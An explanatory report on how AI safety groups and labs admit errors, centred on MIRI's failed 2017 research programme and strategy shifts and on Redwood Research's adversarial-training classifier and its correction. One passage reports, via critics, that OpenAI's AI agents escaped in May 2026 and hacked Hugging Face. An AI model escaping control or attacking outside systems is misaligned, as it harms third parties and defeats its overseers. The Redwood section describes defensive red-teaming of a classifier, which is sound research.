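# How AI safety organizations and AI labs admit their mistakes

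## What an organization's admission of error is and the forms it takes

An organization admits an error when it states in public that something it planned, decided or did was wrong or did not work. Groups in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, do this more formally than most organizations. Some learned the habit from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help others.

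In December 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reported that its three-year search for new foundations for AI systems that would reliably act on human values had "largely failed", in the words of its executive director, Nate Soares (MIRI, 2020). The project avoided gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which nearly all modern AI systems learn. Soares wrote that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He did not know why it had failed. He could not rule out poor execution by MIRI, but the subject might have been too hard or the theory flawed. Some staff left, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter.

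MIRI kept the research private by default, so a donor who wanted to know how badly it had gone had little beyond the word of the people who ran it. Most readers of admissions of error are in the same position, because a donor, a job applicant or a legislator usually cannot judge whether a line of safety research is sound or whether a lab's newest model is dangerous. They have to decide whom to trust, and the way an organization talks about its own errors is one of the few signs they have.

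An admission of error is imperfect evidence about an organization, since the organization writes it itself. A long list of mistakes may come from a careless group or from an honest one. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made* advises readers to look directly at what the organization has produced "rather than just taking our word for things", and Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* has the same sentence. Outsiders can do this for a conference programme or a handbook, but not for private research or an AI model that only the developer's staff have used.

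### The organizations

MIRI says it was the first organization to work on aligning superhuman AI with human values as a technical problem. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under another name, to make smarter-than-human AI arrive sooner. Within about three years he had concluded that such systems would be hard to align, and the institute changed course. It now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves that problem.

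GiveWell researches and funds programs in global health and development, not AI, but it belongs here because other groups copied its habit of listing its errors in public. The Sentience Institute, a research organization, says the mistakes pages of GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators inspired its own. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and supports hundreds of local effective-altruist groups. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, ran inside CEA from 2016 to 2020. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours has become independent of Effective Ventures, the legal entity it once shared with CEA, and now concentrates on careers that could help AI go well.

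The other two are companies that build AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit foundation still controls the business, which is now a public benefit corporation (a company legally required to weigh a public purpose alongside profit). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its founders broke away from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

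### Five forms

A strategy retrospective is a document in which an organization judges its past plan and sets out what it will do instead. MIRI's 2020 update is one, although MIRI had not yet chosen a new plan and could only list possibilities.

A mistakes page is a web page where an organization keeps a list of its own errors and what it did about them. The November 2025 version of GiveWell's page has more than forty dated entries going back to 2006, including one for "overaggressive and inappropriate marketing" in December 2007. Some entries stay open for years. In 2018, GiveWell first listed its failure to publish much of its research, and in 2025 it was still reporting how much work remained.

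A reversal is a change of policy to the opposite of an earlier public position, whether or not the organization calls the earlier position a mistake. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the trained version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse. It then released progressively larger versions, discussed the effects in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, and released the full model before the end of the year. Whether this counts as a reversal is debatable, because OpenAI had called the original decision an experiment, and ending an experiment is a weaker kind of reversal than abandoning a principle.

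An organization rewrites a commitment when it changes the terms of a promise it has already published. GiveWell made a small change of this kind in May 2020, when it revised its privacy policy so that it could share donors' personal information with firms that helped with its marketing. More important cases are Anthropic's and OpenAI's revisions to their safety policies, which set out what each company will do before it builds or releases a dangerous model. Rewritten commitments are easy to miss because the new text usually replaces the old, and readers have to compare the versions. GiveWell makes this easier for its mistakes page by linking to earlier versions, back to 2015.

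An incident report is an organization's published account of a specific failure it was responsible for. OpenAI published one in the summer of 2026 after AI agents it was running hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An organization can admit the same error in several forms. After changing its privacy policy, GiveWell used the new freedom in a way it later regretted. It told the donors concerned, then described the episode on its mistakes page.

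### Changes of plan and apologies

Organizations also change course without having made a mistake. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. It reasoned that AI companies might plausibly build AGI within a decade and that few people were working on the risks. Neither reason implies that the earlier plan was a mistake, since it could have been right given how the world looked at the time.

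An organization admits an error when it says that it should have acted differently, given what it knew or could have found out at the time. A plan overtaken by events does not meet this test, but a case described by 80,000 Hours does. According to its *Our mistakes* page, the group led its most engaged readers between about 2017 and 2019 to think that it cared much more about AI, compared with its other long-term priorities, than it did. In early 2020 it informally polled several of these readers and then asked its own staff. The readers thought that it valued AI careers two to five times more highly, relative to those other priorities, than the staff actually did.

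Some documents combine an admission of error with a judgement about outside circumstances. Soares wrote in 2020 that MIRI was moving too slowly given how near AGI might be, which is partly a criticism of MIRI and partly a judgement about AGI timelines. Readers do not always distinguish the two. When MIRI announced in 2024 that policy and communications would probably come before research, one commenter praised the "impressive epistemic humility" this must have taken. That is only one reader, but the remark suggests a temptation for organizations, which can get credit for admitting error without naming anything they did wrong.

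An apology expresses regret to the people whom an error affected, and an organization can admit an error without apologizing. MIRI's 2020 update, for example, contains no apology. GiveWell tends to apologize privately and log the error publicly. When a staff member found in 2012 that GiveWell had published unapproved notes of conversations with two organizations, it emailed both to apologize and recorded the error on its page. A heartfelt apology can still explain little about the error.

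### Candor

Candor here means how fully and how promptly an admission states the error, its cause, who bore the harm and how large it was, compared with what the speaker knew. The comparison matters. Soares could not name the cause of MIRI's failure because he did not know it, and he said so, which is candid. Someone who knows the cause and writes around it is not, even if the two texts look much alike. Since outsiders rarely learn what the speaker knew, they have to work from the text and from whatever comes out later. Five questions help:

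1. Is the error specific?
2. Does the organization name a cause in its own conduct?
3. Does it name those harmed?
4. Does it give the size of the error or the harm?
5. How long was the disclosure lag, the time between learning of the error and telling the public or those affected?

CEA's entry about an unread inbox does well on the first criterion. In 2021 nobody checked the email address for questions about admission to a conference, and CEA discovered this after 36 days, a week before the event. The entry also meets the second criterion, since the staff member responsible had failed to check the inbox.

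Organizations have the most room to shift blame when they explain what caused an error. In 2020 some listeners found 80,000 Hours' private podcast feed and downloaded a rough cut that included material the guest had asked to have removed. The hosting company had wrongly assured 80,000 Hours that nobody could find the feed by searching. 80,000 Hours reports this but also lists mistakes it may have made itself, including trusting the company and doing too little research on alternatives. CEA goes further, saying that for its 2016 conference it used messages it now considers dishonest, such as fake deadlines.

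For the third question, an admission can "name" people by identifying the group and what happened to it, since naming individuals would often harm them again. CEA writes that late payments from one of its grant programs contributed to difficult financial or career situations for some recipients, though it does not say how many. It also says that its page mostly covers mistakes that affected outsiders rather than its own staff, so the absence of harmed employees from the page is not evidence that there were none.

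Admissions state the size of an error less often than its date. Giving What We Can says that a recurring donation wrongly kept in its records from 2014 to 2023 inflated the reported total by $96 million. An admission can also estimate the size, as when 80,000 Hours repeats an outside analyst's view that its 2018 evaluation overstated its impact on the career changes it tracked by a factor of two.

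The lag between learning of an error and admitting it is hard for outsiders to measure, because they often know only when the error happened. Giving What We Can's wrong total stood for years, but the group confirmed the problem during its 2023 evaluation and had it on the page by April of that year. The lag was short, so the case reflects more on the group's record-keeping than on its honesty. GiveWell's privacy error was brief, but its public account was slow to appear. On July 12, 2020, GiveWell used some donors' email addresses, in scrambled form, to find similar people on Facebook. It deleted the resulting list on July 30, after realizing that donors might have wanted a chance to opt out, and posted its account more than ten months later, in June 2021. GiveWell also emailed the donors, but the entry doesn't say when, so they may have found out sooner.

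The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from critics. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, dates the first escapes by OpenAI's agents to May 2026 and the hacking to July. According to the post, OpenAI "came kinda-sorta clean" at the end of July, and an investigation in August showed that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and Soares (who posts as So8res) have warned about this for years, so their account is not neutral. The date of the first escape also doesn't establish when OpenAI's staff learned of it, and without that nobody can calculate how long OpenAI took to admit it.

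Admissions also differ in whether an organization volunteers them before outsiders know of the error or is forced into them after outsiders have exposed it. Giving What We Can volunteered its admission about the $96 million. CEA's admission that it was slow to pay out money from its donation funds is closer to forced. In April 2018 it promised more information within a few weeks, but it published that information in August, after a community member had written another post to complain. 80,000 Hours' admission that it had overstated its impact falls in between, because an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found the problem by questioning people whom 80,000 Hours had counted as successes. A forced admission can still be detailed and accurate, but it gives readers who cannot check for the next error themselves less reason to think the organization would disclose it unprompted.

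### Cost

An organization that admits an error may lose money, staff, legal position, standing, or freedom to act by doing so. People often confuse these losses with the losses caused by the error itself. MIRI lost staff in 2020, but it attributed the departures to its move away from work that had suited them, and they would presumably have left even if MIRI had announced nothing. CEA writes that its online forum's reputation was damaged and has not fully recovered. It blames the quality of discussion there in early 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major scandal for effective altruism. The entry on CEA's mistakes page did not cause that damage. Volunteered admissions are the best place to look for losses caused by the admission, because outsiders learn of the error only from the admission.

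AI labs have more legal risk to consider than a small charity does when admitting a mistake. OpenAI decided that its nonprofit would stay in control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and officials with such power can treat an admission as evidence. A listed company must also consider its shareholders, who can sell their shares or sue.

The least visible effect of admitting an error is that it can limit an organization's freedom to act. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. If Anthropic one day admits that it moved too fast, outsiders will hold that promise against it and may press for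 a slower schedule than the company would choose.

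## MIRI's strategy updates from 2017 to 2026

MIRI's December 2020 admission is easier to judge alongside what the institute said about the same research beforehand and what it did afterwards. MIRI has published many statements about its plans over the years, so outsiders can follow the project from start to abandonment even though they have seen very little of the research.

### The new directions of 2017

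From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical work on what an ideal agent is. Its researchers asked, for instance, how an agent should reason about logical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it should choose between actions. According to MIRI's own history, its leaders looked at the money going into AI and the speed of progress in 2017 and became more worried that smarter-than-human systems might arrive fairly soon. They continued the mathematical work and added projects that needed much more engineering.

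MIRI explained these projects in a 2018 post and summarized them again in 2020. It was "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", the search for good solutions that goes on inside any learning system. MIRI hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, which produces a network of numbers that nobody designed in detail and whose reasoning developers struggle to read. It was also looking for parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition", meaning roughly that a person could follow the steps as reasoning and not just as arithmetic. It also ran experiments on particular alignment problems.

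MIRI's ambition to find a better way to build AI helps to explain its secrecy, since such a method would also help people who did not care about safety. A MIRI employee, replying to readers of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), confirmed that the institute had made its research private by default years earlier because it feared speeding up progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

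In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new directions but said the concrete results so far had disappointed it. Both can be true, since a team can learn a lot from failed attempts, but donors could not tell which mattered more. MIRI ran a fundraiser that year and did not run another until 2025. In December 2020 Soares said the project had largely failed.

### What failed and what did not

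Some readers took that verdict to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. One of them started an online discussion on that premise, and a MIRI employee replied that the institute was scaling back its 2017 research directions but still pursuing agent foundations. The reader had been using "agent foundations" loosely, for any attempt to understand agency from the ground up. The two lines of work are easy to confuse because both sought "foundations" and both came from the same small institute.

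The December 2020 post, in which Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, quoted Soares, supports the employee's account. Bourgon singled out two pieces of theory from the year's public work, neither of which belonged to the failed programme. Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. Bourgon also warned that MIRI's public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so outsiders who judged MIRI by its papers were judging the part of its research that had not failed.

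Later events have blurred the distinction. MIRI eventually pulled back from agent foundations too, though for lack of time and not because it found the mathematics wrong. It kept the agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it. By the end of 2025, it reported supporting only "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house (MIRI, 2025). According to the 2020 entry on MIRI's history page, progress was slow "both at MIRI and in the field as a whole" and the leadership lost faith in both. The page does not mention that one particular programme had failed, or that its leader had said so.

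### What the 2020 post concedes and withholds

The three causes that Soares left open point to different lessons. If the execution was poor, another group might succeed with the same idea, and donors might reasonably pay for the attempt. If the subject was too hard, nobody should try again soon. If the theory was flawed, publishing it would be useful because others could find the flaw. Bourgon reported that many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought they might rescue the projects by working out what had gone wrong in their approach. That favors the first two causes, although he didn't rule out the third.

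Outsiders could not choose between the three, or even tell whether MIRI had stopped too early. MIRI's secrecy also made the admission less useful to other researchers, who learned that one attempt to do without gradient descent had disappointed MIRI but not which ideas it had tried.

After the failure, MIRI remained pessimistic about most other groups' proposals for aligning AI, writing that its disappointment "hasn't reduced our pessimism about the field of alternatives". This is consistent, since the failure of one approach is no evidence that a different one works. Still, MIRI's leaders had misjudged their own favourite project, and one might have expected them to become a little less confident in their judgements of both their own work and other groups'. They did so in part. Bourgon wrote of "increased uncertainty about the best angle of attack" and suggested that MIRI might house a more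 varied set of approaches, but he also said that its next directions would probably not resemble those popular elsewhere.

The post has a mixed record on the five questions about candor. It identifies the programme that failed but is vague about what the programme consisted of. It names MIRI's own conduct as one possible cause without committing to that explanation. Among those harmed, Bourgon mentioned departing staff without saying how many there were, and thanked donors without telling them what their money had bought. He also gave no figure for the cost, which must have run to millions of dollars, since the programme had been MIRI's largest focus for several years and the institute spent at least $5.4 million in each year from 2019.

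MIRI seems to have disclosed the failure soon after recognizing it. Bourgon partly credited the decision to move away from the 2017 projects to the spring of 2020, when the pandemic led many researchers to live and work together in the countryside. There they tested ideas faster and changed direction more often, and he called the move away from those projects the biggest such change. If so, MIRI reached its conclusion after March and published it by December. The disclosure was also voluntary, since nobody outside MIRI had seen the research and it could have let the programme fade without announcing its failure.

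Five years later, the MIRI employee who answered donors gave a blunter account of what may be the same project. Speaking for himself, he said that "the research push of 2020/2021", a many-person project built on a speculative idea, was absolutely the right bet but had resulted in essentially nothing. The dates don't fit a programme begun in 2017, so he may have meant its last phase or a successor. He was harsher than Soares about the results and kinder about the decision, and readers have no better way to check his judgement than Soares's.

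### Regrouping, and "Death with Dignity"

For the next two years MIRI had no settled plan. It looked for a better strategy, gave smaller-scale support to both agent foundations and the 2017 projects, and wrote up its views at length. It also helped set up shared offices for other safety groups, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. In 2020 Bourgon wrote that some staff were still trying to rescue the 2017 research, but he did not report the outcome when he looked back on this period in 2024.

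The most widely noticed statement of these years was a post by Yudkowsky on LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of his writings. The title of the post, published on April 1, 2022, announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". Yudkowsky argued that humanity was very unlikely to solve the alignment problem, but that people should still work to improve its slim chances, because dying after a serious attempt would be more dignified. The date suggested a joke, but most of the text seemed serious, and Yudkowsky left the question open in the post.

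Readers disagreed about whether the 2022 post had been honest. In 2024 one of them called it a fake strategy update and welcomed the real one as an improvement on a "misrepresentative resignation to death". He apologized for his tone a few days later but left the comment up, because more readers had marked agreement with it than disagreement and he thought MIRI ought to know how many people distrusted its public statements. Another commenter replied that, in his experience, people usually found MIRI candid whether or not they agreed with it. He granted that the post had been "needlessly confusing" but said that this was different from dishonesty.

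MIRI does not seem to have counted Yudkowsky's post as a statement of strategy. In the January 2024 update, Bourgon called the December 2020 post "our last strategy update". But an organization's position is hard to separate from the opinions of its best-known founder. In the same update, Bourgon illustrated MIRI's outlook with Yudkowsky's late 2021 remark that the gameboard looked "incredibly grim". Since MIRI uses Yudkowsky's words to express its own position, it is understandable if readers assumed that his post described MIRI's strategy.

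MIRI has since been clearer in at least one case. A statement in its list of updates from autumn 2026 names a staff researcher, Aaron Scher, as its author and adds that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorse it "on behalf of MIRI".

### The move to policy in January 2024

Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced in January 2024 that MIRI would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. If governments were not ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

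Bourgon gave two reasons for the new plan. First, MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in 2022 and 2023, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median guess was nine years to AGI. Second, MIRI had become more hopeful about politics. An essay by Yudkowsky had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week in March 2023, and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had opened a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

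Most of this is a change of circumstances and not an admission of error, though Bourgon included MIRI among those who had made little progress on alignment. MIRI's decision to spend most of its effort on research and on reaching technical people may have been a mistake. In 2023 it found that the general public and policymakers were more receptive than it had expected and that their responses were reasonable. Bourgon did not discuss whether MIRI should have found this out earlier. He may have had a good answer, since the success of ChatGPT changed the public's mood and nobody knows how a similar campaign would have gone in 2018.

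The update includes a colleague's objection to the decision, which few organizations do. The objection appears in a footnote under the name Lisa, presumably Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme. She agreed that MIRI could help with communications in the short run, but thought research was its greater strength and should keep a substantial share of its effort. She wanted more experimental staff and more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She would have directed this work to government science advisers and decision-makers in the labs, not to the public, because she did not expect much from regulation within one to three years. In another footnote, Bourgon reported that Soares and Yudkowsky held a more radical view than the institute's plan implied. They thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of intelligence,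 and should first find ways to make people smarter.

Thiergart lost the argument about priorities, but MIRI took up some of what she wanted. In April 2024 Harlan Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, announced a new team for technical AI governance, or research on how governments could limit and monitor AI. The team had two members, including Thiergart, and planned to examine the labs' safety policies and advise standards bodies. These plans were close to what she had asked for, but the team has since worked mostly on how to enforce a halt.

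Many replies to the January update were warm. One reader called the change "rational, timely, humble, and very useful", and another offered MIRI his organization's research on how to talk to the public about extinction. Some critics thought MIRI was repeating an old fault. A commenter who had argued with the institute since 2011 recalled that it had then been too confident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and said it now seemed too confident that alignment was out of reach. Another pointed out that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. He thought their lack of success was only weak evidence that the problem was hopeless, and added that physics had gone through long periods of apparent stagnation that ended suddenly.

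Others worried about the effect on people outside MIRI. One thought that by "giving up" the institute had demoralized young researchers who might have made progress. Someone replied that the news was demoralizing, but that an organization should do what it believes will work and not pretend otherwise to keep others trying. That seems right as a matter of honesty. But the argument is convincing only if MIRI's judgement of the problem is sound, and outsiders cannot examine the most direct evidence of that, MIRI's years of experience with its failed programme.

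### Where the strategy stands

MIRI's position has hardened since. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (May 2024), the institute adopted the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its main project in 2025 was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. That December, MIRI described two main teams. A communications team of about seven people works to alert the public, and a governance team works out how a halt could operate, including by drafting an international agreement.

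MIRI pursued the same aim in 2026. According to its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), the institute had started a daily news service called AI StopWatch, argued in *The Hill* that the US government should lead a global halt, and prepared six governance papers for a workshop at a large machine-learning conference. Its researchers had compared four ways governments might handle advanced AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Soares repeated the call for a halt in an interview, reported that autumn in Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. He wanted to end the training of general-purpose systems but continue research on narrow ones for purposes such as cancer treatment and safer cars.

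MIRI now summarizes its past on its website by saying that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency." Critics still doubt that it has learned enough from its errors. Replying to the 2025 fundraiser, one complained that Yudkowsky had long expected AI to come from hand-written programs and had never explained why his conclusions stayed the same once learned networks took over. The critic saw "a general pattern of reluctance to admit mistakes". He later warned that his memory of some old exchanges with Yudkowsky and a MIRI colleague had proved unreliable. A book review he quoted also credits Yudkowsky with admitting that he was wrong about neural networks. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that the choice of technique was never central. He argued that any system powerful enough to do what people want from it will be very hard to make safe, whatever method produced it, and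 that learned networks make things worse because their builders understand them less.

They disagree about whether MIRI's argument depends on how AI works. If it does, MIRI owed its readers a new argument when Yudkowsky's forecast turned out wrong, but if it doesn't, the forecast was a side issue and a brief admission is enough. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* similarly complained that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a program that would then improve itself, and had played down the importance of computing power. Such forecasts are public and dated, so outsiders can hold MIRI to them, which they cannot do with the 2017 research.

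Another critic of the fundraiser asked for a list of MIRI's projects and budgets over several years, including which projects had succeeded and which had failed. The employee who answered said that MIRI published some of this in some years, but valued the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one. He thought that donors who wanted a known product should give it less money. He was frank about this approach, but it leaves donors about where they were in 2020, dependent on MIRI's own word for what worked.

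### The money

Bourgon had expected MIRI to spend $6.8 million in 2020, and no more than $7.4 million. In December he forecast slightly more than $7.4 million, and MIRI later put the year's total at $7.7 million, its highest between 2019 and 2024. He attributed most of the excess to the pandemic and the cost of moving staff, and none of it to the failed research. By then MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. With that much money, it decided against a formal fundraiser. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would make its case to donors once its plans were "more solid". MIRI deserves some credit for not asking the public to fund a plan it did not have, though it also had enough money to wait.

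MIRI says generous donors in 2020 and 2021 allowed it to wait five years. Its *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2021, among its largest contributors. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*, a machine-written page and so a weak source, puts MIRI's 2021 income at $25.6 million. If that is roughly right, MIRI had its highest income right after announcing its failure, during a cryptocurrency boom. It still held $19.7 million at the end of 2023. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* covers 2024 and 2025.

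| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions and grants | $0.60 million | $2.29 million |
| Investment income | $1.42 million | $1.79 million |
| Total income | $2.07 million | $4.58 million |
| Spending on research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Spending on outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Total spending | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |
| Net assets at year end | $15.24 million | $12.37 million |

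MIRI's spending changed with its strategy. Research fell from half of all spending to less than a quarter, while outreach rose from about a quarter to half. The table understates the shift because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, so spending on technical alignment was lower than the research figures.

MIRI was also living on its savings. In 2024 its investments earned more than twice what donors gave. At the end of that year, its net assets included $6.1 million that donors had allowed it to spend only after a set time. MIRI received only $0.6 million in contributions and grants during 2024, so donors must have given nearly all of the $6.1 million before it announced the move to policy. They gave that money when MIRI was best known for research, and MIRI became free to spend it in the year of the book campaign.

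MIRI finally ran a fundraiser in December 2025, raising $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. About $1.8 million came from individual donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 155 of the roughly 350 donors had given before and supplied 62 percent of the individual donations. MIRI called this its best fundraiser ever and acknowledged missing the target. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million. MIRI says all this roughly tripled its reserves.

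These figures cannot show how the 2020 admission affected donations. Open Philanthropy made its 2020 grant before the post, so the grant was not a reaction to it. MIRI hardly asked for money in the five years after the post, so the low contributions of 2024 are uninformative too. By the time it did ask, it had replaced research with public campaigning, AI had become front-page news, and cryptocurrency prices had fallen. Any of these changes could have affected donations more than a five-year-old post did.

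The fundraiser's figures for returning donors come closest to a test of how the admission affected donations. But MIRI counted only those who gave, and did not publish how many earlier donors stayed away or why. A few very large gifts also dominate the totals, so a single donor's decision can outweigh hundreds of others. Isolating the admission's effect would require knowing what the same donors would have given if MIRI had kept quiet, and experiments are a better guide to that than accounts.

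## Research retrospectives at Redwood Research, Google DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute

Outsiders could not check MIRI's statement that its 2017 research had failed, because MIRI kept most of that research private. Redwood Research began an experiment in 2021, made overly strong claims about it in 2022 and corrected them later that year. Redwood published its numbers as it went, so readers can compare the claims with the correction.

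### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood wanted to guard against an AI system that behaves well almost all the time but could cause a disaster with a single failure. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, said in an interview that academic work on robustness often settles for systems that withstand perhaps half of attacks (Filan, 2022, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*). Redwood was aiming for "as many nines as we can", meaning 99.9 percent reliability or better.

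The team tested the idea on fan fiction. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce a new injury. The team chose injury as an arbitrary stand-in for catastrophe because ordinary people can recognize it but no simple program can check for it. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each proposed sentence was to contain an injury. The system kept drawing new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

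Redwood then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that fool a model and training the model on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, began with a classifier trained on 166,210 labelled story snippets. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples of injuries intended to get past the classifier, and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, reworded these into another 12,514. For the last round, the researchers built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors used it to make 4,904 more examples. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed an equal number of ordinary snippets whenever it added new ones.

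The May 2022 version of the paper reported in its abstract that filtering cut the share of sentences containing an injury from about 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent. But that was the result for the first classifier, before any adversarial training. The improvement came from a very strict threshold, with the system accepting a sentence only if the classifier put the chance of injury below about 0.2 percent. The system rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, yet people who compared the results with unfiltered ones saw almost no loss of quality.

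Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack, but had no measurable effect on ordinary text. The final version of the paper, which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives these figures:

| | First classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random test set | 2 | 2 |
| Minutes to find a failure, without the tool | 20 | 44 |
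| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |

The test found only two misses in each case, too few to detect a modest improvement. The doubling in attack time is clearer, but a contractor with the tool could still beat the final classifier in less than half an hour, and Redwood had hoped for a system that, as far as it could tell, never failed.

### The correction

One reader asked under Redwood's first blog post whether the project had worked at all, since attackers needed only twice as long as before. By August, Ziegler was telling Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". On September 17, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, he wrote that the team "fell well short" of its target. He called the tone of the first post too positive and said the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood also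 put a notice at the top of the old post so that new readers would see the correction.

The team admitted this voluntarily, though critics had prompted it to. Its first paper already included the figures showing how modest the gain was, so the main fault was emphasis.

However, one number did change: the estimate of how much the tool sped up contractors. In May, Ziegler and colleagues claimed that it made them ten times faster at finding failures, based on an informal test with one contractor, who found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it. The final paper replaced that test with a larger one, in which the tool made contractors between one and a half and two times as fast. The September post gives the new figure, rounded to twice as fast, as a sign that the tools "seem strong", but doesn't mention the tenfold claim.

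The post is more critical of the classifier itself. After publication, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive at the time, spent about 40 minutes with the tool looking for a blatant failure. He found a story in which a man kneels peacefully among flowers and then dies as his eyes explode. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10 percent, low enough to let the sentence through. The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the tool-made examples it was trained on. At an ordinary threshold of 50 percent, it classified more than 99 percent of the tool-made examples set aside for testing as harmless, although people had labelled most examples of this kind as injurious.

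Ziegler traced much of this to Redwood's own choices. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical example, a character's remark only implies that she saw someone's throat cut the day before. Redwood never trained the classifier on enough blatant cases to ensure it would catch them. It also updated the classifier only once during the last round of attacks, which let contractors repeat the same tricks. Ziegler suspected that much of the classifier's apparent gain in robustness came from learning to spot the style of those tricks. If he was right, even the doubling in attack time overstates what Redwood achieved.

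Ziegler also thought the task was badly chosen. A classifier could miss an injury simply because it misunderstood the sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without anyone learning much about alignment. The catastrophes Redwood feared, such as an AI system hacking the data center it runs in, take skill, and a system with that skill should be able to refrain from causing them. He therefore wanted future tests that only a competent model could fail.

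None of these explanations refutes the original idea. Ziegler wrote that the project had not shown adversarial training to be a dead end, since better choices might have produced better results. That is plausible, but it is also what a disappointed team would like to believe. Soares's account of MIRI's failure also left open whether the cause was poor execution or a hopeless subject, but Redwood's readers, unlike MIRI's, had something they could dispute.

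Quintin Pope, a commenter, gave Thomas's exploding-eyes story to GPT-3 and found that it recognized the injury if he asked it to reason step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had found the example by attacking Redwood's classifier and a different model would have different weaknesses. Pope answered that GPT-3 also got it wrong when asked directly, so the step-by-step method seemed to explain the correct answer. They didn't settle the question. Another commenter thought Redwood was now being too hard on itself, since an unfinished task is not necessarily a failed one. When someone asked why the team was stopping if it knew what to fix, Ziegler answered that the fixes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team would learn more quickly from simpler experiments.

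In 2023, outside researchers made a harsher criticism. They argued that Redwood should have expected to fail, because specialists had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers robust, with little success, and Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem. Thomas agreed with one critic that the closest earlier work was on text examples that people had written to fool a model. He added that a sentiment classifier from Meta's Dynabench project, built with such examples, had seemed much easier to fool than Redwood's. That is some evidence of progress, though it rests on his own informal trial.

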